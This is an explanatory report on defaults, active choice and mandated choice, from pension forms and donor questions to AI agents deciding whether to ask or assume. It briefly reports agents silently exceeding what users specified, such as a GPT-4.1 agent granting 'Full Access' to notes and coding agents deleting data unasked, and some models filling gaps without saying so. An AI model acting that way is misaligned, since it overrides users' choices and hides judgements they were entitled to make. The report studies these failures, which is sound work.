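# Active and mandated choice as alternatives to letting an AI's defaults decide

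## What defaults, active choice and mandated choice are

Active choice means asking a person to choose without filling in an answer beforehand. Mandated choice is stricter, because the person cannot proceed, or cannot obtain something else, without answering. Both are alternatives to a default, which is the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing. Economists and legal scholars developed these ideas in work on pension plans, organ donor registers and software settings. The ideas now also apply to AI systems, because people give them tasks with instructions that leave much undecided, and the system must either decide for itself or ask.

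Suppose a town asks an AI to draw up a plan for a vacant riverside site. The law and the townspeople's common norms permit any share of housing there, from 0 to 100 per cent, and nobody has told the AI what share the town wants. The share is then an open question, meaning that the instructions and the applicable rules leave it undecided and several answers are permissible. But the plan has to specify a share, so somebody has to supply one.

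Gaps like this are common. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people usually cannot declare in advance everything that might matter to them. They also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query included information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope such as a time period or a place. The sample covers only three people and the queries they chose to rewrite, so it doesn't show how often requests in general have such gaps. The researchers presumably knew some of the missing information all along. The riverside site is different, because the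 town may have no view about the share of housing until somebody asks.

### Pension forms, donor questions and browser screens

In the United States, many employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k). The default is what happens to a new employee who does nothing. She stays out of the plan under opt-in enrolment and is put into it under automatic enrolment, also called opt-out. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large financial firm that had used active choice instead. Until November 1997, it required all new full-time employees to hand in a form within 30 days stating whether or not they wished to join.

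New Zealand's driving licence application is a clear example of mandated choice. Applicants must tick Yes or No when asked whether they would be willing to donate their organs when they die. The transport agency, NZTA, cannot give a licence card to anyone who ticks neither box, according to its page for applicants, *Organ and tissue donation*. The answer has no effect on the right to drive. Ticking Yes only puts the word DONOR on the card, and the family still has a say after the person's death.

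Britain announced a softer arrangement in *Driving up organ donations* (2011), a government news story. People applying for a licence online would have to respond to the donor question before they could continue, but they could tick "I do not wish to answer this question now". The only other boxes were for people who wanted to register and people who already had, so applicants could not answer "no".

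Apple's browser choice screen began as an active choice and became a mandated one. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms, has obliged Apple and Google to show European users a list of web browsers to pick from. Apple's first version had a "Not Now" button that let users put off the decision. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple later removed the button. AI companies also mandate choices about their own settings. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* told users of its assistant Claude that to keep using it after 8 October 2025, they would have to choose whether the company could train models on their chats.

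### What happens when nobody answers

In practice, it is very hard to offer an active choice with no default at all, because something has to happen to the people who do not reply. This report uses "fallback" for what happens when someone is asked a question and either does not answer or refuses every option.

The pension firm's fallback was to treat a missing form as a decision not to join, though it did not publicise this. Only about 5 per cent of new employees failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to reminders from the personnel department and to the packet the form came in, which was full of other forms that, unlike it, were required by law. When the firm dropped the form and gave new employees a telephone number to call instead, those who did nothing were still left out of the plan, but initial enrolment was 28 percentage points lower. A fallback and a default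 can therefore specify the same outcome and still have very different effects, because people are expected to answer before a fallback applies, whereas a default lets them proceed without answering.

Mandated choice also has a fallback, and it is harsher. The New Zealand applicant who ticks nothing gets no card. If the AI asks the town about the riverside and the town never replies, the site stays vacant, so 0 per cent of it goes to housing. That is one of the permitted answers, but nobody would have chosen it. Whoever designs a question therefore also has to decide what happens if no one answers, or accept whatever happens without a plan.

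### Four ways an AI can handle an open question

The AI with the riverside brief could settle the question silently by writing a plan with 60 per cent housing. The figure would appear among the drawings and drainage calculations as though it followed from the brief, and the council might never notice that it had a choice.

Agents often fill in unspecified details without asking the user. In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to share some notes with someone who was apparently only an acquaintance. The user didn't specify the level of access, and the agent shared the notes with the software's preset of "Full Access". Similarly, a coding agent told to "clean up" some data may delete the records with missing values without checking that this is what the user meant. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask about ambiguous instructions,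 describes this kind of silent guess as the most common failure when the agent has a single turn to respond.

The AI could also write the same plan but open it with a note that nobody had specified the share of housing, that it had assumed 60 per cent, and that any other share would be lawful. The 60 per cent is still a default, since it stands if the council does nothing, but the council can now see it. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while the Qwen models and Google's more often filled in missing information without saying so. They give the example of someone who relies on public transport and books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

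The AI could instead ask a clarifying question, one it puts to its user before acting because the request allows several readings. It might ask what share of housing the council wants and add that the AI will go ahead with 60 per cent if the council would rather not decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, calls this arrangement "simplified active choosing", in which people may either choose or take a default.

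Finally, the AI could refuse to draw anything until the council gives a figure. This is mandated choice, with the plan withheld instead of the licence card.

An AI can sometimes avoid all four by covering every likely answer. In *AgentHabit*, a simulated parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. When there are only a handful of possible answers, covering them all may be quicker than asking. This works less well for the riverside, because a hundred and one plans would be too many, and an AI that drew only three would have to decide which three.

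An AI also has to recognise that a question is open, or it will settle the question silently. Wen and colleagues found that research agents struggled to recognise when a query lacked critical information, and often went ahead without asking even when they recognised the gap.

### Why defaults stick

People tend to stay where a default puts them, so it matters which of these the AI does. A council that dislikes the 60 per cent in the plan may still leave it there. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). Where the outcome was a yes or a no, people took an option on average about 27 percentage points more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. But the results varied widely. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so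 the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

The usual explanations for why defaults affect behaviour are that changing them takes effort, that people put off the change, and that people read the default as a recommendation. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested these explanations separately in a field experiment with 949 employees of an Afghan mobile phone company. They randomly assigned each employee to contribute either 0 or 5 per cent of their salary to a savings account by default, and employees could change the rate. Those who started at 5 per cent were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing two months after the launch, about the same effect as a 50 per cent top-up on whatever they saved.

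Everyone knew about the lottery, so nobody had much reason to take the starting rate as advice from the employer. People could switch just by texting the personnel department. Text reminders made no significant difference, but a session with a financial consultant did get people to switch, and it was the only thing that did. The part of the session most closely associated with switching was help in working out how much they would save at different rates. The effort that kept people at their starting rate seems to have been mostly that of thinking the decision through. Delay also played a part, as employees who gave extra weight to the present over the future were significantly more likely to stay at that rate.

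That experiment removed the recommendation by design, so it cannot show that recommendations never matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people could read them as the designer's recommendation, and also when people saw them as the existing state of affairs. People find it harder to give up an option they feel they already have, as members of the same team explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*.

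In the riverside plan, most of this favours the AI's number. Changing the share would mean rethinking rents, parkland and traffic, which the council can always put off. A figure in a finished plan from a capable system also looks like expert advice, even if the AI had no particular reason to choose 60 over 40.

If the council adopts the plan unchanged, it doesn't follow that the town wanted 60 per cent housing. Goldin and Reck show in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* that someone who observes a default effect often cannot tell whether it reflects a real preference or a mistake. If it reflects a real preference, the best policy tends towards a default that as few people as possible will want to leave, whereas if it reflects a mistake, the best policy tends towards getting people to choose for themselves.

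Before browser choice screens appeared in the EU, many people had apparently been using the preset browser because nobody had asked them to choose. From fifteen months after the European rule took effect, Firefox use on Apple's mobile devices in the EU was about 113 per cent higher than Akesson and colleagues estimate it would have been without the rule. On Android, where mainly new devices showed the screen, the figure was 12 per cent. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven authors. Apple's later version of the screen also puts a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, which may account for part of the rise on Apple devices.

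### The case for asking

One argument for asking people to choose is that it makes the decision theirs. The philosophers MacKay and Robinson object to presuming that people consent to organ donation, because such a default bypasses people's reasons and so intrudes on their autonomy. They prefer mandated choice. *Autonomy by Default*, a commentary on their argument, offers a narrower version, which is that if people are to give their organs to others, it must be because they actively consented. On either version, someone who answers has made the decision in a way that someone who failed to object has not. Likewise, a town that picks 60 per cent has made a decision in a way that a town that overlooked the figure has not.

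A default also treats people alike when their needs differ. Carroll and colleagues imagine a workforce of young single parents who are short of cash and older employees who need to build up savings fast. No single savings rate suits both groups. A personalised default, based on what the designer knows or predicts about one person, can fit that person better. Sunstein thought such defaults might be "the wave of the future", according to *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, The Regulatory Review's report of a seminar he gave, though he acknowledged that they require a lot of personal information. He favoured active choosing where preferences are diverse, where people know things about themselves that the designer does not, or where they do not trust the designer.

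A default can also hide value judgements. A share of 60 per cent implies a view about how much homes matter against open land by the water. "Full Access" implied a view about how far the user trusted a near stranger. The people concerned might have agreed with both views, but nothing prompted them to consider either. Asking them to choose makes the judgement visible, so they can argue about it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes this a general aim for AI design, calling for assistants that make human knowledge and judgement count for more as the systems grow more capable.

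In *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, Sunstein (2017) is wary of a general rule of asking people to choose. He argues that whether to ask depends on the benefits and drawbacks, such as whether people find the choice a burden or a pleasure and whether a default would satisfy most of them if they were well informed. He also argues that forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one is itself paternalistic.

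Asking people about everything raises four difficulties. Answering takes effort, and people may still get the answer wrong. Too many options, or options that are too complex, may lead to a worse decision, less satisfaction or no decision at all, which researchers call choice overload. People may also decide less well after making many earlier decisions, which is known as decision fatigue. The fourth difficulty is framing, because every question has an agenda-setter who decides which options to offer, in what order and in what words. For its browser choice screen, Apple considers only iPhone browsers that at least 5,000 people in the EU downloaded in the previous calendar year, according to its *About the browser choice screen in the EU*. An AI that asks the town to choose between 40, 60 and 80 per cent housing has already ruled out a riverside park.

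## When requiring a choice does better than setting a default

Requiring a choice tends to work better than setting a default when people want different things and would otherwise put off deciding, provided they know enough to choose well. Much of the evidence comes from pension saving, particularly from a financial firm that required new employees to fill in a 401(k) form. Carroll and colleagues measured the form's effects and then built a model of when other employers should do the same.

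### What the pension form achieved

The study compared two groups of roughly 2,300 new employees each. People hired between January and July 1997 received the form, while people hired in the same months of 1998 received only a telephone number to call if they wanted to join the plan. In both groups, people who did nothing were not enrolled. Three months after hire, 69 per cent of the form group were in the plan, against 41 per cent of the telephone group.

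The 28-point gap shrank to 17 points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half, because people in the telephone group kept signing up. They took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the form group had reached in three months. So the form mostly brought forward a decision that many employees would have made anyway, which makes it hard to argue that it pressured them into saving.

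Carroll and colleagues found little sign that the deadline made people answer carelessly. Soon after hire, the form group had chosen savings rates similar to those that comparable employees in the telephone group had at 30 months, and their choices showed less unexplained variation. The researchers admit that the lower variation is ambiguous, since choices would also vary less if people in a hurry had ignored their own circumstances.

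The form made the most difference to people who were slow to save. The form group was well ahead among employees with small pension balances relative to their pay, but the two groups were almost identical among those with large balances.

This was not a randomised trial, and the firm changed more than the form in November 1997. It also moved from paper to telephone, and Carroll and colleagues had no data to separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of using paper. The firm also began to offer loans from the plan, more investment funds and more frequent statements. These changes probably made the plan more attractive to the telephone group, in which case the true effect of the form was larger than 28 points.

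Another change could have had the opposite effect. Under the paper system, employees who missed the first 30 days expected to wait until the following January to join, which may have hurried some of them into joining. But if that were the whole explanation, the gap should have closed within a year. The comparison also covers only people who stayed at the firm for about a year and a half or more, and it doesn't measure what they saved elsewhere.

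Reminding people about a decision seems to do much less than requiring one. At another company, researchers posted a survey to 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan, asking how much they should be saving and when they planned to enrol. Only 123 replied. Over the next four months, 3.3 per cent of those who replied joined the plan, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't. The survey made people think about their pensions, but they could answer it without deciding whether to join.

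More recently, *How Do Behavioral Approaches to Increase Savings Compare?* compared several methods within the US military between 2016 and 2018. Active choice was about 10 times as effective as sending messages, and automatic enrolment about 100 times as effective. Active choice was the most cost-effective method for small firms and automatic enrolment for larger ones, presumably because automatic enrolment costs more to set up. However, this ranking treats more saving as success, so an employer who wanted each person to save at the rate that suited them might rank the methods differently.

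### A model of when to require a choice

The model that Carroll and colleagues built starts with an employee whose savings rate is at the default, d, although her ideal rate is s. Switching takes effort, which costs her an amount c. This cost varies at random from one period to the next, since some weeks are busier than others. She can pay it once and have her ideal rate from then on, or she can wait. Each period of waiting costs her

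L = κ(s − d)²

where κ (kappa) sets how much a mismatch hurts. Because the distance is squared, being 10 percentage points away from her ideal is four times as bad as being 5 points away.

Waiting can be sensible, because next month may be quieter, but people also procrastinate. Economists call this present bias, and the model represents it with a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. The employee multiplies everything in the future by β, so if β is 0.5, a loss next month feels half as bad as the same loss today. She switches only when the effort it would take that month is below a cutoff, c\*. A lower β lowers the cutoff, so a procrastinator holds out for an easier moment.

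Her expected total loss, φ (phi), is then

φ = E(c | c < c\*) · P(c < c\*) + (L + φ) · P(c > c\*)

The first part is the average cost of switching when she draws a cost low enough to switch, multiplied by the chance that she draws one. The second part covers the case in which the cost is too high, so she loses L and faces the same problem next period. That is why φ appears on both sides.

When an employer requires a choice, employees can't wait, so each incurs whatever cost they happen to draw, which averages E(c), and none suffers L. The model's planner compares E(c) with φ, giving future losses their full weight because the planner considers present bias a mistake.

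Suppose that the switching cost is equally likely to be anything between 0.25 and 1.75, that κ is 100, and that the employee's ideal rate is 5 points from the default. L is then 0.25 per period, and requiring her to choose on the first day gives her an average loss of 1. If she has no present bias, then by the equation her expected loss under the default is about 0.87, so she is better off being free to wait for a period when the switching cost is low. If her β is 0.5, she waits too long and her expected loss under the default is about 1.10, so she is better off being required to choose on the first day.

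When β is 1, nobody in the model gains from a required choice as long as they are free to leave the default, because they leave it exactly when that is worth the effort. So the model's case for requiring a choice depends on procrastination. The variation in people's ideals affects how strong that procrastination has to be.

Carroll and colleagues show that when people have some present bias, the best policy is always one of three. If people procrastinate only mildly and have similar ideals, the employer should set the default in the middle of the range, because most employees will then be close enough to their ideal that keeping the default does them little harm.

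If people procrastinate mildly but their ideal choices differ widely, an "offset" default, placed towards one end of the range, does better, such as a savings rate of zero. Employees who want to save a lot lose so much at zero that they act at once, while those who want to save little lose little by waiting. This goes against the common advice to pick the default that the fewest people will want to leave.

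Active choice is best when people have a strong tendency to procrastinate. If their present bias is moderate, active choice beats a central default only when their ideal options also differ enough. If the bias is severe, active choice does better however similar their ideal options are, because even people close to the default would keep putting off a change they ought to make.

### When people know too little to choose well

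The model assumes that employees know their ideal rate better than the employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for decisions about how much to save. In a survey they cite, workers said they should ideally save 14 per cent of pay on average, close to what many financial experts would recommend. Two-thirds of the households surveyed recognised that they were saving too little.

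Requiring a choice is much less reasonable when employees are deciding how to invest the money. Many people know little about investments and choose poorly among them, and some treat the employer's default fund as advice. Requiring these people to choose would make them spend effort to reach a worse result. A default is therefore better for people with little financial knowledge, so long as whoever sets it knows better. The paper suggests splitting the decision, so that employees have to state a savings rate but their money goes into a default fund unless they pick another. An evidence review for New Zealand's Retirement Commission is more cautious even about the savings rate, concluding that people with low financial literacy may do worse when forced to choose one.

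But people who find it hard to choose are also the most exposed to a bad default. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12 per cent of pay, so staying at the 12 per cent default was probably a mistake. The employees who stayed there had incomes about a third lower than the pattern among other employees would predict.

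In a similar example on a national scale, Germany began in 2013 to enrol people starting "mini-jobs", which then paid at most 450 euros a month, in the public pension scheme unless they opted out. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (2026) that this raised enrolment by 23 percentage points from a base of about 6 per cent, although most people opted out immediately. Opting out took a one-page form, and there were no funds or savings rates to choose between.

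Because so little effort was involved, the researchers think inattention explains most of the effect. When they compared survey answers with official records, they found that about a quarter of workers were wrong about whether they were enrolled. The default affected these workers almost twice as much as the rest. About half of those enrolled under the new rule were short of cash, so an illiquid pension with low returns may have been a bad deal for them. Requiring a yes or no would at least have made them aware that they had a decision to make, though the study did not test whether they would have chosen well.

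### Whether reluctance to choose is a cost or a mistake

Carroll and colleagues assume that switching takes real effort and that present bias exaggerates it. Because other explanations of why people stay at a default lead to different advice, Goldin and Reck start from behaviour alone. An employee who stays at a poor default acts as if leaving it would cost some sum of money. Part of that sum may reflect real burdens, such as time and worry, and part may reflect mistakes, such as overestimating the work or never thinking about the matter.

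If most of the apparent cost is real, forcing people to choose is the worst policy available, because everyone then bears a cost that many had good reason to avoid. The firm studied should induce its employees to choose if less than about 8 per cent of the apparent cost is real, or about $160 for the median employee. Above that, it should set the default that the fewest would leave. If employees save too little even when they choose, the best policy shifts towards a high default.

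It is hard to establish whether the real cost of leaving a default is above or below Goldin and Reck's $160 threshold. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates that people behave as if leaving a savings default costs about $250, where earlier studies had suggested thousands. If all of that were real effort, the cost would be above the threshold, but if half of it were inattention, it would be below. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and data, but it suggests that the answer could go either way. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) found that virtually any default savings rate could be the best one, depending on why people stick to defaults and whose view of their welfare one adopts, which makes a general rule even harder to find.

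Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) found in *Optimal Default Options* that when leaving a default is only a small burden, a well-placed default is better than active choice unless people give later consequences less than a third of the weight they should. When there are only a few options, as with a yes-or-no question, a default that few people want to leave is better even if people underweight later consequences more than that.

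They also point out that this kind of theory applies only when the hard part of choosing is carrying out the decision, such as finding and filling in a form. If the hard part is working out what one wants, an incentive to choose may only lead people to choose without much thought. In the Afghan savings experiment, Blumenstock and colleagues found that thinking the decision through was a large part of what held people back. In cases like that, requiring an answer doesn't ensure that people have thought about it, and none of these models can show how much a required choice would help.

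### Smaller long-run effects of automatic enrolment

Automatic enrolment is a weaker rival to active choice than early studies suggested. Those studies found that it raised participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points, but its effect on how much people end up saving is much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in savings rates, or both. Methods like those of the early research would have put the average gain in saving at 2.6 per cent of income. The estimate fell to 0.6 per cent after the study followed people for longer and counted the money that leaked out of their accounts.

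Part of the difference arose because employees who were not automatically enrolled later raised their savings and caught up. Many people also opted out of the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43 per cent accepted the first one. People often changed jobs, some before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew an average of 42 per cent of their balances in cash. Choukhmane likewise finds that the gains from automatic enrolment had faded by 36 months, though enrolling people automatically still made savings less unequal. In a review of this research, the economist Jonathan Reuter adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

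These findings weaken the case for automatic enrolment, but they don't necessarily strengthen the case for active choice. Carroll and colleagues had argued that deciding two years earlier in every new job could add up to a lot of money by retirement. Later results from Choi and Laibson, who co-wrote that paper, suggest that much of such a gain could disappear each time someone changes jobs. Also, if people who start late save more afterwards to compensate, delay does less harm than it appears to, so there is less reason to force an early decision.

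### A simple comparison of costs

A one-shot simplification of the model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that people get a single outcome that nobody can change afterwards, so that waiting and procrastination play no part. Their ideals are spread evenly over a range of width w, and the default sits in the middle. The average squared distance from the middle of such a range is w²/12, so the default loses

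κw²/12

per person on average. If the designer asks instead, each person bears the cost c of answering. People may also answer wrongly. If their mistakes have a standard deviation of σ (sigma) and are as likely to be too high as too low, the average loss from asking is

c + κσ²

With κ at 100, c at 1 and no mistakes, asking does better than setting a default once w is above about 0.35, meaning that people's ideals span more than about 35 percentage points. If their answers are typically off by 5 points (σ = 0.05), w has to exceed about 0.39. These values of κ and c are only illustrative.

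Whether requiring a choice does better depends heavily on how long people would stay at a wrong default. The pension firm's employees could save at most 17 per cent of their pay, so their ideal savings rates could not span more than 17 percentage points. Over a single period, a default does clearly better under the formula. If people would stay at the wrong rate for 12 periods, the default does 12 times as much harm, and requiring a choice does better once the range exceeds 10 points.

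Even if answering takes no effort (c = 0), requiring a choice does worse than setting a default whenever people's mistakes are typically larger than the differences between their ideal options. For example, if employees all want much the same mix of investments but would pick funds almost at random, they are better off with a sensible default.

The formula also makes the default look better than it may be, because it assumes that the designer knows where the middle of people's ideals is. If those ideals span 20 points, a default in the exact middle loses only 0.33, much less than asking does, but a default 10 points off centre loses 1.33, which makes asking the better policy.

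### Applying this to an AI

Procrastination gives an AI agent less reason to ask its user for a choice when the action is finished at once, such as sending an email or booking a train. The user has no months in which to put off changing the default, so any loss comes immediately, as in the one-shot comparison. But some actions leave a lasting setting. When an agent shares notes with "Full Access", the access remains until somebody removes it, and the user can put that off just as an employee puts off changing a savings rate.

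Procrastination can also be a reason not to ask. In the model, people who have to choose do so immediately. The pension firm came close to this because it had a deadline, reminders and a packet of compulsory forms. An AI that waits for the town's answer about the riverside site may have none of these. A council that would put off changing a figure in a finished plan may also put off supplying one when asked.

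When a company gives its assistant one default for every user, differences between people matter as much as they do for pensions. For a single user, the relevant uncertainty is what remains about their preferences after the AI has used what it already knows. The value of information from one question is also worked out from that remaining uncertainty. Personalising the default can narrow the range of preferences it has to suit. However, if the AI has misjudged the user, the default will be a poor fit, and the resulting loss can easily outweigh the inconvenience of asking.

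The comparison also depends on whether users can see and correct the default. Suppose users' ideals span 50 points and changing a default takes as much effort as answering a question, with κ and c as before. If everyone looks at the default and changes it when that is worth the effort, the average loss is 0.73, compared with 1 for asking. If nobody looks, it is 2.08. A stated default therefore beats asking only if more than about 80 per cent of users check it, even assuming that checking takes no effort. Few users are likely to check when an AI settles the question silently.

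Ignorance of the subject also matters in the same way when an AI asks people to choose. Someone who doesn't understand file permissions may choose the wrong access level, and a town council is unlikely to know the best diameter for a drain. The AI can split the decision, as with savings rates and investment funds, by asking the council how much it values new homes compared with open land and working out the drainage itself.

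An AI may also be able to make a question easier to answer, much as the financial consultants did in the Afghan experiment. It could show the council what 40 or 60 per cent housing would mean for rents, traffic and parkland before asking for a figure. If the AI's projections were accurate, the council could answer with less effort and less risk of a mistake.

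## How an AI agent decides whether to ask or assume

An employer decides once, for everyone, whether to require a choice, but an AI agent may face that decision many times within a single task. Usually nobody tells the agent which questions are open, so it has to notice them itself, work out who or what could settle each one, and judge whether an answer would be worth the interruption. It needs to do this before it can sensibly choose between asking, stating an assumption and proceeding silently.

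### Who can settle the question

Suppose the AI notices that the riverside brief omits the building height limit and the share of housing. The height limit is in the town's planning code, so the AI can look it up, and asking would only waste the council's time. The council has never decided the share of housing, so the AI can't find it in any document.

Wen and colleagues argue that research agents need to learn to distinguish what more searching can resolve from what only the user can supply. Searching for the wrong things wastes computation. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or transcribing audio, and made parts of the instructions vague or left them out. When it was unclear which files or data sources to use, agents used about 67,000 more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run than with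 full instructions. They probably used many of these to find and compare possible sources. They still succeeded only about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent with full instructions.

An agent can also ask users for things they don't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller model write questions about 500 software bug reports with information removed. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's inner workings. Longer lists of questions had a smaller share of answerable ones and did not reliably lead to more fixed bugs.

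### The value of an answer

Once the AI knows that only the user can settle a question, it has to decide whether to interrupt her. The usual rule is to ask when the value of information, meaning the expected improvement from learning the answer before acting, is greater than the cost of asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* writes the value of a question a, after a conversation h, as

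V(a | h) = E<sub>o</sub>[ max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y) | h)

Here y is anything the AI might produce, U(y) is how good it would be for the user, o is her answer, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the result the AI can expect if it hears her answer before choosing what looks best, and the second is the result it can expect if it chooses now.

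Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A wrong guess means a loss of 10, and asking means a loss of 1. If the AI guesses, it should pick the more likely reading, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. It should ask instead, because its loss is only 1 if it gets a correct answer.

People sometimes misread a question or give an answer they didn't mean. Suppose asking loses 1, acting on a wrong choice loses 10, and the AI guesses wrong 30% of the time. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is still better than the 0.3 × 10 = 3 from guessing. But if a wrong choice loses only 2, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and asking loses at least 1, so the AI should guess.

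More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of acting on the wrong one, c the cost of asking and e the share of answers that are wrong. Asking is better when

(1 − p − e) × L > c

If the AI's guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right (p = 0.7) and the burden of asking is 1 (c = 1), the AI should ask when the harm from a mistake would be more than about 3.3 on the same scale. That threshold rises to 5 if one in ten of the user's answers is wrong. If the user would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, her answers are no more reliable than the AI's guess, and it shouldn't ask however harmful a mistake would be.

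Stating an assumption can be better than asking or guessing silently. Suppose the user has an even chance of noticing a wrong assumption in time, and that noticing reduces the loss from 10 to 2. The expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, which is better than a silent guess but worse than asking. If the user would notice nine times out of ten, the expected loss falls to 0.84, and the AI should state its assumption and carry on. This only works if the action can be undone, unlike sending an email to the wrong person.

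A question can also tell the AI a lot about the user without being worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could affect the choice, but asking which airline she prefers would only reveal something about her.

An agent has to estimate these numbers itself. If a wrong guess loses 10 and the agent is 98 per cent sure of its reading when it should be only 70 per cent sure, it will put the expected loss from guessing at 0.2 instead of 3 and won't ask.

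### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies under which a model should weigh asking against assuming in roughly this way, though without numbers. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should consider how hard the task is to get right with the information it has, how serious a wrong assumption would be, how much effort it would take the user to answer a question, and whether the user is available to do so. If a mistake would be minor, the model should usually make a reasonable attempt, state its assumptions where that helps, and invite corrections.

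Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. The best time to stop for confirmation is generally just before a potentially destructive action.

In the formula, carrying on with other work reduces the burden of asking, and making reversible choices reduces the harm from being wrong. An AI following this advice could ask the council about the share of housing and work on the riverside paths while it waited. Both policies help only if the model detects its own uncertainty.

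### What happens when agents can ask

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether asking improves results. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took office, programming and tool-use tasks and removed one or two pieces of information from each, producing 285 incomplete versions. They ran five models three times on each version, with and without a tool for asking the user, and counted a task as a success if any of the three attempts succeeded.

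Asking recovered much of the performance lost to missing information, but usually not all of it. On 100 of the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 100 per cent with full instructions, 47 per cent with information missing, and 78 per cent when information was missing but it could ask.

The models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models could ask, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet's stayed at 79 per cent. Asking more did not always bring a larger gain, though. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question.

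Models also respond to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Sonnet asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its work was also less complete with the executive, and asking raised the average score for partial progress by only 16.7 points, compared with 25.6 with the waiting user.

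Better questions can reduce this trade-off. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rewarded it for avoiding repetition, for asking things a user could answer, and for asking about the kinds of information most closely linked to success. They then tried it on 250 incomplete bug reports:

| Questions written by | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
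|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | none |

The results for CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three bugs, so CLARITI's achievement is that it asks fewer questions. By the study's measure, only about 37 per cent of either model's questions were answerable. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than asking nothing. They think unanswerable questions did harm by cluttering the information passed to the coding agent.

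CLEAT addresses the earlier step of deciding whether a question is worth asking. During training, at points where the agent could ask a question, the system runs the rest of the task several times with the question and several times without it. The average difference in results is the question's measured value. A separate small model learns to predict these values. Once deployed, the agent asks the available question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is positive.

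This measures what the question is worth to the particular agent. A question has no value if the agent will ignore the answer or would have got the same result without it. On a set of travel-planning tasks, CLEAT scored 63.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative method. On another test, with both complete and incomplete requests, it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 77.5. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried steering the training towards the questions that revealed most about the user. This did worse than steering by value in all six settings they compared, and worse than no steering in two of them.

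### What simulated users leave out

In the LHAW, CLARITI and CLEAT experiments, a program plays the user. In LHAW and CLARITI, it is a language model that has the complete instructions or bug report. It replies at once, never gets annoyed, and has a settled answer to every question about what the researchers removed. In the formula, e and c are both close to zero, which makes asking look better than it may be with people.

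These tests therefore can't show whether real users would know the answers, put up with the questions or reply before the work was due. They also leave out cases like the riverside, where no complete version of the brief exists. The council would have to form a view before it could answer, and there would be no hidden text to check its answer against.

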